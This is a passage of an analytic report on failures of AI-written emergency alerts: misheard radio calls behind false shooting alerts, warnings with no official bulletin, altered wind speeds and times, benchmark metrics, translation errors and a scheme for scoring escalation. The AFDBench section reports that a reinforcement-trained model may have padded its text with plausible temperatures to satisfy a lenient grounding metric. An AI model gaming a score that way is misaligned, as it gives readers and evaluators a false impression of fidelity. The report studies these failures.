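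### Misheard words

Several of the most alarming false alerts began with a few misrecognized words.

| Place | On the radio | In the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Bend, Oregon | "Shop with a Cop", a charity event | "Shot with a cop" |
| Mount Vernon, Missouri | "Show me out at", before the name of an elementary school | "Shooting at" the school |
| Orange, Massachusetts | The name of a person at Town Hall | "Shooter at Town Hall" |

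The BBC reported the Bend case in December 2025, along with several other false or inaccurate CrimeRadar alerts since October. The officers in Bend were taking children shopping for toys. Erin-Leigh Hoffman, who retold the case for the Athol Daily News, described the recording as murky but clear enough for a listener to make out "Shop with a Cop". The speech recognition still got the phrase wrong. A Bend police official quoted in Futurism's *Radio Slop* pointed out that the alert suggested someone had shot an officer on duty, which was especially frightening for police families.

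The Mount Vernon alert went out on April 10, 2026, and school officials activated their plan for a shooting. According to Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids*, CrimeRadar apologized and traced the error to its transcription. The company said its system had corrected the alert and stopped distributing it once users flagged it as false. It also said it had strengthened its verification of incidents involving schools and firearms.

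The Orange error came 17 days after Mount Vernon's. Police Chief James Sullivan had radioed for a cruiser to go to Town Hall and check that a certain person was there. After a summary that turned the person's name into a shooter reached social media, a dispatcher told the police chief in neighboring Athol, who called Sullivan to ask about the attack. CrimeRadar's spokesperson told the Athol Daily News that the report had not met the app's "escalation criteria for high-stakes incidents", and that no user or police agency had sent feedback on it. The app shows only the past two weeks of incidents, so the report can no longer be compared there with the radio call. If the report did mention a shooter, the criteria failed to flag one of the most serious claims the app could make.

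In 2019, a spokesperson for Citizen, another crime app, told Mother Jones (*It Creates a Culture of Fear*) that a team of analysts, including former journalists and first responders, chose which incidents to publish and labeled the unconfirmed ones. By August 2025, AI was writing some alerts and sending them before any employee had read them, according to three sources in 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*. Employees could add context and remove private information only afterwards. One alert changed "motor vehicle accident" to "murder vehicle accident". The crash was presumably real, but the invented murder would change how people nearby reacted.

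Whether any of these summaries was unfaithful depends on what counts as the source. A summary that reports a shooting agrees completely with a transcript that reads "shooting at", but it is false if the recording is the source. An office that drafts alerts from radio calls could make this mistake, but one that gives a model a written bulletin won't, because it has no transcription step.

### Exercises, mixed channels and old posts

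In other cases, the software may have recognized the words correctly but misreported the event. The Frederick fire was an exercise, and so was a shooting in Waco, Texas. KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* reported that an app had merged traffic from the main channel with traffic from a back channel that police were using for training, which resulted in an alert that an officer had been hurt in a shooting. A volunteer who supplies radio feeds in Minnesota described a similar mix-up in reply to Enforcer52 in the forum thread *CrimeRadar has apologized for the distress caused by false crime alerts*. CrimeRadar's software mistook a mock fire rescue for a real one, and the volunteer received Facebook messages about it for almost two hours. Another member wrote that the company had since blocked police tactical channels. Forum posts are weak evidence, but these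 two fit the pattern in Frederick and Waco.

In December 2025, CrimeRadar sent alerts falsely reporting that a teenager had been shot in downtown Columbia, Missouri. Police Chief Jill Schlude checked where the app said the information came from. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025) reported that the app cited dispatches from three counties, none of them in Columbia's jurisdiction. One was in the Kansas City area and another in the southeast of the state. The app also referred to "Genevieve County", which does not exist, although Missouri has a Ste. Genevieve County.

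The Columbia case is closer to written alerts than the Idaho map is, because a language system produced the false place name in running text. It also shows that an alert can describe an incident with no source even when each piece of the alert has some source. A coder who checked only whether each phrase appeared somewhere in the input might pass every phrase, so the coder also has to check that the phrases belong to the same event.

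In the fall of 2025, an alert on Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, reported an active shooter at a federal facility in Boulder. Nextdoor generates alerts with software from a company called Samdesk. A police spokesperson told a Colorado newspaper that the AI had taken the information from an old online post. Residents called the dispatch center while officers rushed to find out what was happening. Nextdoor has since added verification steps for mass shootings and wildfires, and now lets local agencies flag mistakes on a map of alerts.

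These failures are more relevant to bulletins than the misheard words are. A model that receives the CAP fields for status, area and expiry has to infer much less than CrimeRadar's model did. But the fields help only if the software passes them to the model and the model uses them, and Fadurudeen's weather-advice system accepted test products as real alerts.

Some false alerts have no known cause. In December 2026, police in Delmont, Pennsylvania, told residents that robberies, assaults and gunfire described in alerts from Life360, a location-sharing app, were "fictitious". WPXI's *Delmont residents report getting fake crime alerts in Life360 app, police say* (2026) quoted the police chief as saying it was unclear how or why the app was producing the alerts. The case may or may not involve a language model.

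Where someone has identified a cause, the problem was usually in the input, which the software had misrecognized or mixed up, or which was out of date. No case in this group clearly shows a model receiving an accurate, complete account of an event and inventing a different event. This is a reason not to use CrimeRadar's record to estimate how often models invent incidents when they rewrite bulletins, but it isn't evidence that they never do.

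### Warnings with no bulletin behind them

In July 2026, the China Meteorological Administration publicized a case in which an entire weather warning lacked an official source. A public service platform had sent residents text messages about extreme rain, phrased as a friendly reminder. 王 (2026), in *乱发AI生成的暴雨预警，一平台被查处*, reported for the Beijing News that investigators found the platform had used AI to collect scattered information from the web, generate the warning and send it automatically, without checking with the local weather service. The message differed greatly from the official forecast, and the authorities learned of it through public complaints.

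Officials summoned the manager responsible for the platform and ordered the company to stop issuing weather information, delete what it had already published, explain the violation, and set out corrective measures with a timetable. The report does not mention a fine, give the wording of the message, or name the web pages the AI had used, so an outsider can't tell whether the model made up the extreme rain or copied it from another post. Either way, the input was unofficial and fragmentary, so this is another example of a model working from scant source material, not of one adding false details to a good bulletin.

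Article 22 of China's Meteorology Law reserves public forecasts and severe weather warnings for the state's own weather stations. The World Meteorological Organization's *WMO Register of Alerting Authorities* quotes the rule in English: "No other organization or individual may issue to the community such forecasts and warnings". Under Article 38, the authorities can warn violators, order them to correct the breach, and also fine them up to 50,000 yuan.

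The ban restricts who may issue a warning, regardless of its accuracy. That July, as Typhoon Bavi approached eastern China, bloggers used AI weather models to post their own predictions. Peng reports in *Chinese bloggers warned amateur AI forecasts may be illegal* that state media warned the posts could be illegal. Such models calculate the weather from atmospheric data and can be accurate, but even an accurate forecast from a blogger would lack legal authority. The administration told companies that make weather content with AI to verify it against official data and to name the issuing station and the time of issue. This implies that a company may pass on an official warning if readers can trace it.

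People can fabricate a warning without a language model. In Hangzhou, a technology company spliced together footage from elsewhere of storms, a tornado and flooded garages, and addressed the video to everyone in the city. It drew more than 24,000 views within hours. Some residents stocked up on water, and others asked whether they should evacuate. 任 and 朱 (2026), in *杭州开出首张虚假气象信息案罚单*, reported that weather records for the period showed no heavy rain or tornado. The city penalized the company under a regulation on weather disasters, its first penalty for false weather information since its enforcement reforms.

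Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes American social media posts that pair AI-generated radar maps with a warning for one state. The text follows a template, with the names of the state and its main cities swapped in, and never gives a date, so the same post always looks urgent. The people behind these posts want views and are not working from a bulletin, but the posts resemble real alerts in their hazards, place names and standard advice about flooded roads.

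Permitted advice raises precision, so a post with three invented claims about a storm and four pieces of standard advice could score 57%, more than the bad Carr County alert. Recall can't be calculated for such a post, because without a bulletin there are no essential facts to divide by. The coder therefore has to confirm that an active bulletin exists before labeling any claims. If none exists, the whole message fails, because there is no warning for the advice to accompany.

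A website can also present a test message as a real warning. At about 11:30 a.m. on February 17, 2026, Japan's weather agency distributed test messages containing warnings for Kobe, having already announced the test. 気象庁's *一部の事業者のホームページで兵庫県の気象警報等が誤表示されています* (2026), the agency's notice later that day, states that some companies' websites displayed the warnings as real. Every number on those websites could still have matched the test message. The agency told the companies to correct their sites and referred the public to its own page. It did not mention AI, and ordinary software that ignores a test marker is enough to explain the mistake.

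### Why an invented incident is hard to doubt

Readers can correct for exaggeration more easily than for an invented incident. If a bulletin forecasts minor flooding and an alert changes this to "catastrophic flooding across the region", readers can look at the river, check another forecast, or remember the last time someone used that word. Many people also discount strong adjectives. But if an alert includes an invented fire, as in "Firefighters are battling a commercial blaze downtown", there is no exaggeration to discount, and most readers aren't downtown to see whether the fire exists.

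The Frederick alert was quickly disproved because one person happened to be sitting in the building. Someone at the scene can easily refute a precise claim, but it is very hard for anyone else to check. A lack of other reports is weak evidence that an alert is false, since a real shooting also has no news coverage or police statement in its first few minutes. Residents can call the police, but the dispatch supervisor in Greenfield, Massachusetts, told the Athol Daily News that such calls can tie up dispatchers who are needed for emergencies. Dispatchers also aren't allowed to disclose certain details.

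Specific details can make a report sound as if it came from a witness. On May 11, 2026, two weeks after the Town Hall scare, CrimeRadar reported another possible shooting in Orange. According to the alert, a crisis hotline had passed on information about a man and a woman near East Main Street, and officers were trying to learn more. Chief Sullivan searched his department's calls and found nothing that matched. The hotline and the officers' inquiries explain why so little is known, so a reader who would distrust a claim like "crime wave hits Orange" has no obvious reason to distrust this report.

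Past events can make an alert more believable. Boulder had a mass shooting at a supermarket in 2021 and an attack on a downtown street in 2025, and its police spokesperson said that false alerts remind residents of those attacks. Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, says people often assume machines are more accurate than humans. CrimeRadar shows a disclaimer above the summary when a user opens an alert, so a screenshot of the notification alone may not include it.

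These reasons come from cases rather than from an experiment in which people read both kinds of alert. The cases do consistently show that an invented incident is hard to correct. A sender can replace a wrong wind speed with the right one, but correcting an invented shooting means telling people that nothing happened, and apps often just delete the post. Boulder's police spokesperson objected that deletion doesn't tell anyone whether the event took place. After a false report of gunfire at an elementary school, police in Streetsboro, Ohio, stamped "fake" across the post in large red letters and shared it on Facebook. A local official told News 5 Cleveland that this had kept panic from starting. Fiesler pointed out that even a clear correction won't reach everyone who saw the original.

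## Changed numbers, places and times

A wrong wind speed in an alert is harder to notice than an invented shooting, because the storm is real, the county does have a warning, and "70 mph" looks as ordinary as "60 mph". Only someone who compares the alert with its bulletin will see that the speeds differ.

No published study appears to have systematically checked rewritten bulletins for altered wind speeds or locations. The examples of changed values are therefore invented unless they cite a source, and the error rates come from forecast text, translation, and rewriting in other fields.

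### Wind, water and heat

Weather offices report wind in different units. US public warnings use miles per hour, marine forecasts use knots, and many other countries use kilometers per hour or meters per second. A gust of 50 knots is about 58 mph, just enough for a severe thunderstorm warning, so a model that changes "50 knots" to "50 mph" describes a gust too weak to qualify. The same error is worse with meters per second. A wind of 25 m/s is 56 mph, and someone who reads "25 mph" instead might leave a tent up or take a small boat out.

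A bulletin may also contain several correct wind speeds. *AFDBench* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an Iowa forecast with sustained winds of 15 to 25 mph and gusts of 30 to 40 mph. "Steady winds of 40 mph" would overstate that forecast, and "gusts of 25 mph" would leave out the speeds that matter to drivers of high-sided trucks.

A language model can also attribute a value to the wrong source. In October 2023, Lawson, Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues (2024), in *Pixels and Predictions*, gave charts from two forecast models to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. GPT-4V mixed up the two forecast models' strongest winds, and it put a cold front in the northeastern states when the front ran from Ohio to the Carolinas. These tests are three years old and used images, so they are weak evidence about how current models handle text. But a similar mix-up is possible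 whenever the input has two values for the same quantity.

An alert that gives a rainfall amount also has to give the period it covers. Suppose 2 inches have fallen and the bulletin forecasts another 1 to 3 inches. An alert that gives 1 to 3 inches as the storm's total is wrong, because the total would be 3 to 5. A resident who remembers that 3 inches didn't flood the street last year might decide to stay. A model can also merge two forecast periods, so that 2 inches tonight and 2 inches tomorrow become "4 inches tonight". People might then drive in the dark when they had until morning to leave.

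A river flood warning usually gives the current level, the level at which flooding starts (flood stage) and the expected peak (the crest). Suppose the river is at 18 feet, flood stage is 20 feet and the expected crest is 23 feet. "The river will rise 23 feet" gives the final level as the amount of the rise, and "23 feet above flood stage" is wrong by 20 feet. "A crest of 18 feet", which gives the current level as the crest, is the most dangerous error because it looks plausible. People who live by a river often know the level at which water reaches their house. If that level is 21 feet, they would leave if the warning gave the correct crest but stay if it gave 18 feet.

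The heat index combines air temperature and humidity to estimate how hot it feels. If a bulletin forecasts 96°F with a heat index of 108°F, an alert might report "temperatures up to 108". A roofer whose thermometer reads 95 could then think the forecast was exaggerated and go back to work. If the alert instead gives the heat index as 96, the day seems safer than it is.

Temperature differences need a different conversion from temperatures. A temperature 10°F above average is 5.6°C above average, so changing only the unit nearly doubles the difference. Canada's humidex, like the US heat index, measures how hot it feels, but it uses a different formula, so a writer can't relabel a heat index value as a humidex value.

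### Places and directions

Short alerts often have no room for the exact area. If an alert names a whole county when the warning covers only part of it, as the Carr County alert did, people outside the warned part may leave home and drive into the storm. If a bulletin names seven counties and the alert names only three, people in the other four may think they are safe. Leaving out the state can also mislead people who see the alert in an app or a screenshot, because about 30 US states have a Washington County.

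An otherwise good summary can get a whole region wrong. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained models to write national forecast discussions from weather data and compared the results with the Weather Service's own discussions. One sample report correctly described a threat of severe storms and flash floods in the southern Plains, but it described the Southeast as stable and largely dry when the official discussion forecast severe storms there. A reader in Georgia relying on this report would have had no reason to prepare. The model wrote the report from weather data and was not given the official discussion to rewrite.

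Directions are easy to confuse because meteorologists name a wind by where it comes from and a storm's movement by where it is going. A northwest wind blows toward the southeast. If an alert changes "northwest winds at 30 mph" to "storm moving northwest at 30 mph", a driver trying to leave the storm's path could drive along it.

Weather Service storm warnings end with a coded line that a model can easily misread. For the Carr County storm, the line would include "2302Z 270DEG 26KT", assuming the county is on Central Daylight Time. The time is in universal time, the direction (270 degrees, or west) is where the storm is coming from, and the speed is in knots. The readable text gives the same facts as 6:02 PM, moving east at 30 mph. A model that copied the code's values without converting them could write that the time was 11:02 PM, that the storm was moving west, or that its speed was 26 mph.

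### Start and end times

A CAP warning that expires at 00:45 UTC on June 10 ends at 7:45 PM on June 9 in Chicago. A model that treats 00:45 as Chicago time puts the end five hours late and on the wrong day.

Time zone boundaries can cause smaller errors. Four counties in western Kansas use Mountain Time, while the rest of the state uses Central. If a warning lasts until 5:45 PM Mountain Time and the alert omits the time zone, people on the Central side may leave shelter an hour early.

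The meaning of words like "tonight" and "tomorrow" depends on when someone reads them. If a forecaster writes at 11:30 PM that a river will flood "tomorrow morning", and the alert goes out at 12:30 AM with the same phrase, a reader may think they have an extra day to prepare. Merging forecast periods can also change the time of a hazard. A forecast of heavy rain tonight and 50 mph winds tomorrow could become "heavy rain and 50 mph winds tonight". People who wake up to a quiet morning would assume the wind had missed them.

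An alert can also mislead by giving the time in the Expires field, when the message expires, as the time the hazard ends. During a two-day snowstorm, a message may expire after a few hours because the forecaster plans to replace it by then. An alert that presents this as the end of the storm could lead people to drive during the worst of it.

### Updated, cancelled and conflicting bulletins

An alert can match the bulletin it was written from and still be out of date. Suppose a model drafts an alert at 6:05 PM, the forecaster raises the expected gusts from 60 to 80 mph at 6:12, and an official approves the draft at 6:15. The alert's wind speed matches the first bulletin but contradicts the one now in force. A coder should therefore compare an alert with the bulletin in force when the alert went out. If the forecaster had instead cancelled the warning at 6:12, the alert would have failed completely,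 because people would have taken shelter from a storm that officials no longer expected to be severe.

Live data feeds make this problem harder to spot. The Weather Service feed that Fadurudeen used returns only active alerts, so a program with a saved copy may have to infer that an alert has ended because it is no longer in the feed. In Fadurudeen's data, the 69 cases with alerts came from only 59 separate events, because the set of active alerts at a location sometimes changed between checks 10 minutes apart and the same alert was recorded again. The weather assistant in that study also passed its model only headline-level fields, so the model would not have received a change that a forecaster made only in the full description.

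Language models do not reliably notice outdated text on their own. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models could tell that a newer clause had replaced the one an answer cited. When a gap in the registry they were given made a replaced clause appear to be in force, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 7% of the outdated citations and a Gemma model caught 31%. When the entry showed only that the registry had no record of an amendment, they caught 16% and 41%. The models also followed false records. When the registry wrongly marked a current clause as replaced, Qwen rejected all nine correct answers and Gemma rejected eight, compared with six and four without a registry. These tests used small models and very few clauses, and none of the documents were weather bulletins. Still, they suggest that telling a model "no cancellation received as of 6:14 PM" is safer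 than "this warning is active".

Two active bulletins can give different times or wind speeds and both be right. A tornado warning until 6:30 PM may cover part of the area under a severe thunderstorm warning until 6:45. A hurricane advisory gives the strongest wind near the storm's center, while the local office gives a lower speed for a county 80 miles inland. If a model merges the bulletins, it might announce a tornado warning until 6:45, or warn the inland county of 130 mph winds. People there might then evacuate and fill the roads that people on the coast need.

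An alert that combines the highest wind, the largest area and the latest end time from different bulletins describes a storm that no agency has forecast, though it may seem cautious. Each value should stay with the hazard, place and time in its own bulletin. Sometimes two bulletins conflict, for example if a river agency forecasts a crest of 21 feet and a city office forecasts 23 feet at the same gauge. Averaging them to 22 would match neither. The alert should use the figure from the agency responsible for the river forecast, and if nobody has settled which agency that is, a person has to call and ask.

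### Altered values in other kinds of rewriting

The closest thing to an error rate comes from medical text. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), language models rewrote patients' accounts of their illnesses in a more clinical style. Of the rewrites in two narrative styles, 34% gave a numerical age that the account didn't contain, and half of these ages were off by eight years or more. Rewrites also included a vital sign, lab value or dose that was not in the account, 29% of the time in one of those styles and 19% in the other. The rate of invention ranged from 5% to 39% across models.

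In most of these errors, the models invented details rather than contradicting the source, because they were filling gaps with what a medical case usually includes. A model could similarly invent an end time for an alert if the bulletin doesn't give one. But most bulletins supply the values that an alert needs, so these errors are probably less common in alerts than in medical text.

*CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025) found that when a Llama 3.2 model wrote plain-language Spanish, its hallucinations were most prominent in dates and numbers, and "2000 people" became "many people". The vaguer phrase isn't false, but losing such detail would be serious in an alert, because someone who reads "until this evening" instead of "until 6:45 PM" doesn't know when it is safe to go out.

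Human writers get numbers wrong too. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 234 correction articles that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023, and counted 79 number errors. That total includes only errors the newspaper noticed and corrected, and there is no count of the numbers it got right, so the data can't show whether models get numbers wrong more or less often than people.

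A direct study of alerts could borrow its coding rules from research on consumer complaints. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) used two language models to compare each complaint with a rewritten version and list every change to amounts, dates, the order of events, who did what, negation and certainty, ignoring differences in style. A change counted as material if a careful complaints handler might reasonably make a different decision because of it. For alerts, the test would be whether a resident might reasonably act differently. Changing the end time from 6:45 to 7:45 would be material, but writing 6:45 as "a quarter to seven" would not.

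### AFDBench

AFDBench tests whether models can write Area Forecast Discussions, in which local forecasters explain the reasoning behind their forecasts. Singh and colleagues collected 7,732 discussions from 13 Weather Service offices between January and April 2026. They paired each one with data from WeatherNext 2, Google's AI weather model, and asked language models to write a discussion from the data. The task is to write a forecast discussion rather than rewrite one, but one of the benchmark's three metrics is supposed to measure whether the text is faithful to its input.

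Met-Align compares the numbers in the model's text with those in the human forecaster's text:

$$\text{Met-Align} = \frac{|N_{\text{model}} \cap N_{\text{human}}|}{|N_{\text{human}}|} \times 100$$

Here $N$ is the set of two- and three-digit numbers in a text. Style-Align works in the same way for 11 technical words, such as "trough" and "advection". Input-Grounding is the average of three checks against the weather data:

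$$\text{Input-Grounding} = \frac{T + W + P}{3}$$

$T$ is 1 if any number in the text is within 3°F of the input temperature, and 0.5 if the nearest is within 10°F. $W$ measures whether the correct wind direction appears anywhere in the text, and $P$ measures whether the text correctly describes the pressure as high or low.

The team trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in two steps. The first step, supervised fine-tuning on discussions written by humans, made no measurable difference. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several versions of a discussion, a program scored them, and training made text like the higher-scoring versions more likely. The team tested the model on 1,033 discussions from the Boston and Morristown, Tennessee, offices, which it had left out of the training data.

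| Model | Met-Align | Style-Align | Input-Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen after reinforcement learning | 13.73% | 0.619 | 0.940 |
| Qwen after fine-tuning only | 14.05% | 0.318 | 0.881 |
| Qwen, untrained | 13.77% | 0.331 | Not reported |
| Mistral, untrained | 12.95% | 0.327 | Not reported |
| Hermes, untrained | 12.84% | 0.338 | Not reported |

The untrained models' scores come from a subset of 200 discussions. Only about 13% or 14% of each model's numbers matched the human text, and training didn't raise that share. Singh and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the input, which covers a single six-hour forecast step, while the human discussions look up to a week ahead.

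A low Met-Align score therefore doesn't show that a model changed any values. A model could copy every input number and still score zero if the forecaster mentioned other numbers. A high score doesn't show fidelity either, because the metric ignores what each number describes. For example, the weather values in the Iowa excerpt are 15, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60. A text with highs of 15 to 25 degrees and winds of 30 to 40 mph with gusts of 50 to 60 mph would match all six, but the excerpt gives highs of 40 to 50 degrees that day and gusts of no more than 40 mph.

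Input-Grounding is just as easy to satisfy. In one published example, from Louisville, Kentucky, the input has a temperature of 68.2°F and a southwest wind. "A high of 20 degrees, with southwest winds gusting to 70 mph" would pass the first two checks, because the definition accepts any number within three of 68.2, even a wind speed. One temperature near the input is enough, even if every other temperature is wrong. None of the checks covers rainfall, wind speed, place or time.

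The rise in Input-Grounding from 0.881 to 0.940 is real but narrow, because the training program rewarded nearly the same three things that the score measures, and the temperature reward was at its maximum from the first step. If the temperature check was also at its maximum on the test discussions, the average for wind direction and pressure rose from about 82% to 91%. Singh and colleagues say the model may have learned to include many plausible temperatures so that one would match, though they think it was using the input.

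The input covers a single time step, so it has no data for the long-term period, but the training program still gave the model credit for including a long-term section. Any specific forecast in that section would be invented, and Input-Grounding wouldn't count it as an error. The Louisville output also mentions a low-pressure system over the Ozarks and a "moisture-starved boundary" across the region, a phrase from the human forecaster's discussion. The input describes conditions at one location, which isn't enough to place either feature. Louisville was not one of the two held-out offices, so the model may have picked up the phrase in training.

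Yu and colleagues come closer to measuring fidelity. They use a language model to split each report into claims and label each one as supported, refuted or neutral against the official discussion. This method would catch the swapped wind speeds, and it caught the false claim that the Southeast would be dry. But when a later sentence repeated that error, the same model labeled the sentence as supported.

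The precision score also leaves out neutral claims. The sample report has four supported claims, one refuted and four neutral, so its precision is 4/5, or 80%. If neutral claims counted against precision, as unsupported claims in an alert should, it would be 4/9, or 44%. The claims are hard to label, even for experts. When three meteorologists labeled the same 100 claims, each pair agreed on only 46 to 57 of them and gave opposite labels (supported and refuted) to 10 to 14.

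### The Weather Service's translation program

A translated alert should keep every fact the same, but readers can misread a number even when its digits are copied exactly, because number formats differ between languages. A reader used to decimal points could take a river level of "2,500 m" as 2,500 meters when it means 2.5 meters. A mistranslated word next to a number can also reverse an instruction, as when "until 6:45" becomes "from 6:45".

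The National Weather Service began its AI translation program in 2021 and works with LILT, a translation company. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program grew from a nine-month pilot at the San Juan, Puerto Rico, office, which had translated forecasts by hand for decades. By June 2025, 30 local offices and the National Hurricane Center were taking part. The languages include Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan.

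In the pilot, software sent each English product to LILT, whose model drafted a Spanish version. A bilingual forecaster corrected the draft, and after each correction the model revised the rest of the sentence. Forecasters had an hour to review the result before the system published it. The system stored approved translations and reused them when an identical English sentence came up again, so forecasters could concentrate on sentences without a match.

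| Hurricane product | Time by hand | Time in 2023 | Word prediction, untrained | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical Weather Outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–3 minutes | about 65% | 95% | 99% |
| Public advisory | 45–60 minutes | 5–7 minutes | about 65% | 95% | 99% |

The time savings are large, but the percentages don't measure factual accuracy. Word prediction accuracy measures how closely the model's words match the human editor's. The remaining 1% could be differences in style or an error such as a wrong wind speed. The memory also helps least with sentences that contain a new wind speed or end time, where fidelity is most at risk, because they aren't identical to old ones.

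The system can send urgent warnings directly to the model, which translates them without human review. LILT doesn't calculate the word prediction score for these translations, so the 95% and 99% figures come from hurricane products that people edited and don't cover automatic translations of warnings that may last less than an hour.

To check automatic translations, the Weather Service has a separate model translate them back into English and compares the result with the original. An English speaker could then spot a changed end time, because an incorrect 7:45 in the Spanish version would still be 7:45 in the back translation. The automatic scores are less useful. The Spanish translation of "Tropical Weather Outlook" exactly matched the human one, but its back translation scored 6.6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures word overlap and tends to score short phrases low. Three of the other metrics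 often gave artificially low scores to text with names and numbers, which most need checking in a warning.

Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues don't report how often the translations change a fact. The public website carries a warning that they may contain errors and omissions, and that the English text is the authorized version. The warning settles who is responsible, but it doesn't help readers who can't read the English.

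Other software can then alter a correct translation. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a Spanish post from the National Hurricane Center into English and turned the term for "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness". Readers could tell something was wrong, but the English version no longer mentioned storm surge, one of the deadliest hazards in a hurricane.

### Italian emergency text

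*ITALERT* (Staiano, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and Google Translate translated 440 segments of Italian emergency advice into English. The text came from a national preparedness campaign and covered eight hazards, including floods, earthquakes and dam failures. Three professional linguists marked errors and scored how serious they were. They found errors in 230 of ChatGPT's segments and 232 of Google Translate's, just over half in each case.

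Style was the largest error category, with 40% of ChatGPT's error total and 34% of Google's. Mistranslation, the category most likely to change a fact, made up 13% and 22%, so the errors don't mean that half the translations were false.

| Meaning of the Italian | English translation | Does a fact change? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities have issued an evacuation order | "The order to stay away" (Google) | Yes, the order is different |
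| Fit a latch so that cupboards stay shut in an earthquake | "Use a stopper to open the doors" (Google) | Yes, the purpose is reversed |
| The elevator may get stuck | "It may stop" (ChatGPT) | Barely, though the danger is less clear |
| If you are indoors | "If you are in a closed place" (Google) | No, but the phrase is awkward |

The first error is the most worrying because the sentence still reads smoothly. People are told to go home and pack a suitcase once "the order to stay away" has been issued, and they could do so without realizing that they have to leave. *ITALERT* has no separate category for numbers, and preparedness advice contains few live values such as gust speeds and end times, so the results are better evidence about changed instructions than about changed measurements. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

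Making a translation easier to read can introduce more errors. In a follow-up study, *Translating Under Pressure*, Castaldo, Staiano and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to translate crisis-related Italian, then trained a second version to use simpler English. Annotators checked 250 segments from each version and found 56 errors in the ordinary translations and 213 in the simplified ones. Most of the 213 were minor, and the two largest groups were omissions and phrases that lost part of their meaning. But the ordinary version also made a factual error, replacing the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development with the United Nations as the source of a statistic. The same kind of error in an alert could name the wrong agency.

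Instead of translating a warning, a model can write it directly in each language. Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026), in *CrisiLangs*, trained a Llama model to do this in English, Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian, and had one native speaker per language choose the best of three versions for 50 events. When the model's instructions included safety guidelines, the Bulgarian reviewer rejected all three versions for 13 events. The Bulgarian and German reviewers mostly reported grammatical errors and unfinished text, and a warning that breaks off early can lose its end time or its instructions. The automatic scores did not reflect the Bulgarian rejections. They were about as high as for the Bulgarian warnings written without the guidelines, where the reviewer never rejected all three versions.

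## Unsupported escalation and false reassurance

Unsupported escalation occurs when an alert states higher severity, urgency or certainty, or a wider area, than the bulletin supports. This can happen even when the alert copies every number and place correctly. For example, if a bulletin describes flooding as possible on Thursday, an alert that reads "Flooding likely Thursday" gives the right hazard and day but overstates the certainty. False reassurance is the opposite failure, where a message says or implies that there is no alert or hazard while an official alert is active.

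The experiments on these errors tested weather advice and urgency ratings of translated text, not the rewriting of bulletins. The real-world cases involve chatbots that answered questions and a graphic that a chatbot made.

### A score for escalation

Severity, urgency and certainty already have ordered levels in CAP, so a coder can number them.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
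| Severity | None | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Extreme |
| Urgency | Past | Future | Expected | Immediate | |
| Certainty | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Observed | |

CAP has no severity level of "none". That level comes from the scale in Fadurudeen's study of weather advice, and it lets a coder score a message that denies any danger.

The escalation score for a dimension $d$ is

$$E_d = a_d - b_d$$

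where $a_d$ is the level that a reader would take from the alert and $b_d$ is the level in the bulletin. In the flood example, certainty rises from Possible to Likely, so the score is +1. A score above zero on any dimension is an unsupported escalation, and a score below zero means that the alert understates the bulletin. False reassurance produces the lowest scores, since a message that denies a Severe hazard scores −3 on severity.

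Coders shouldn't add scores across dimensions, because an alert that raises severity by one level and lowers certainty by one would total zero despite getting both wrong. An average over many alerts is only a rough guide, because the scores count steps without measuring their size. Going from Severe to Extreme may matter far more to a resident than going from Minor to Moderate. "Unknown" has no place in the order, so if the bulletin gives the severity as Unknown and the alert calls the flood severe, the coder should label the claim "not stated" and leave severity unscored.

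Area has no ordered scale either. A simple rule is to score an alert +1 if it covers places outside the warned area and −1 if it leaves out part of that area. An alert that does both, for example by naming the wrong county, is a source conflict and needs no area score.

The bad Carr County alert gets these scores:

| Dimension | Bulletin | Alert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 60 mph gusts (no damage tag) | 80 mph winds (destructive) | +2 |
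| Urgency | Storm already in the county (Immediate) | "Shelter indoors now" (Immediate) | 0 |
| Certainty | "Radar indicated" (Likely) | "Hitting", with power lines down (Observed) | +1 |
| Area | Northern Carr County | Carr County | +1 |

The severity score uses the Weather Service's three damage categories because the example has no CAP severity field. An office can use any official scale that fits its bulletins, as long as it uses it consistently. The alert's late end time doesn't affect the scores because duration isn't one of the four dimensions.

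### Stronger wording with the same facts

Even with the correct wind speed, the Carr County alert would have overstated the evidence if it had read "60 mph gusts hitting northern Carr County". The bulletin's gusts were only "radar indicated", but "hitting" implies that someone on the ground felt them. "Storm with 60 mph gusts possible" would understate the threat, because a warning means more than a possibility. "Radar shows a storm capable of 60 mph gusts" would keep the forecaster's meaning.

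The meaning of an official bulletin can depend on small differences in wording. After an earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast on July 29, 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) put Hawaii under a tsunami watch at 1:33 PM. In its first bulletin, the Center wrote that a tsunami "may have been generated". At 2:43 PM, it upgraded the watch to a warning and changed the wording to "has been generated". At 8:00 PM, it reported that the waves were "now impacting" the state.

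If a model had rewritten the first bulletin as "A tsunami is heading for Hawaii", the alert would have overstated the forecasters' certainty, because they were still investigating whether Hawaii faced any threat. The alert would have been right that day, but the same rewrite would be wrong whenever a watch ends without a tsunami. "Get to high ground now" would also have raised the urgency, because the earliest possible arrival was 7:17 PM, almost six hours away.

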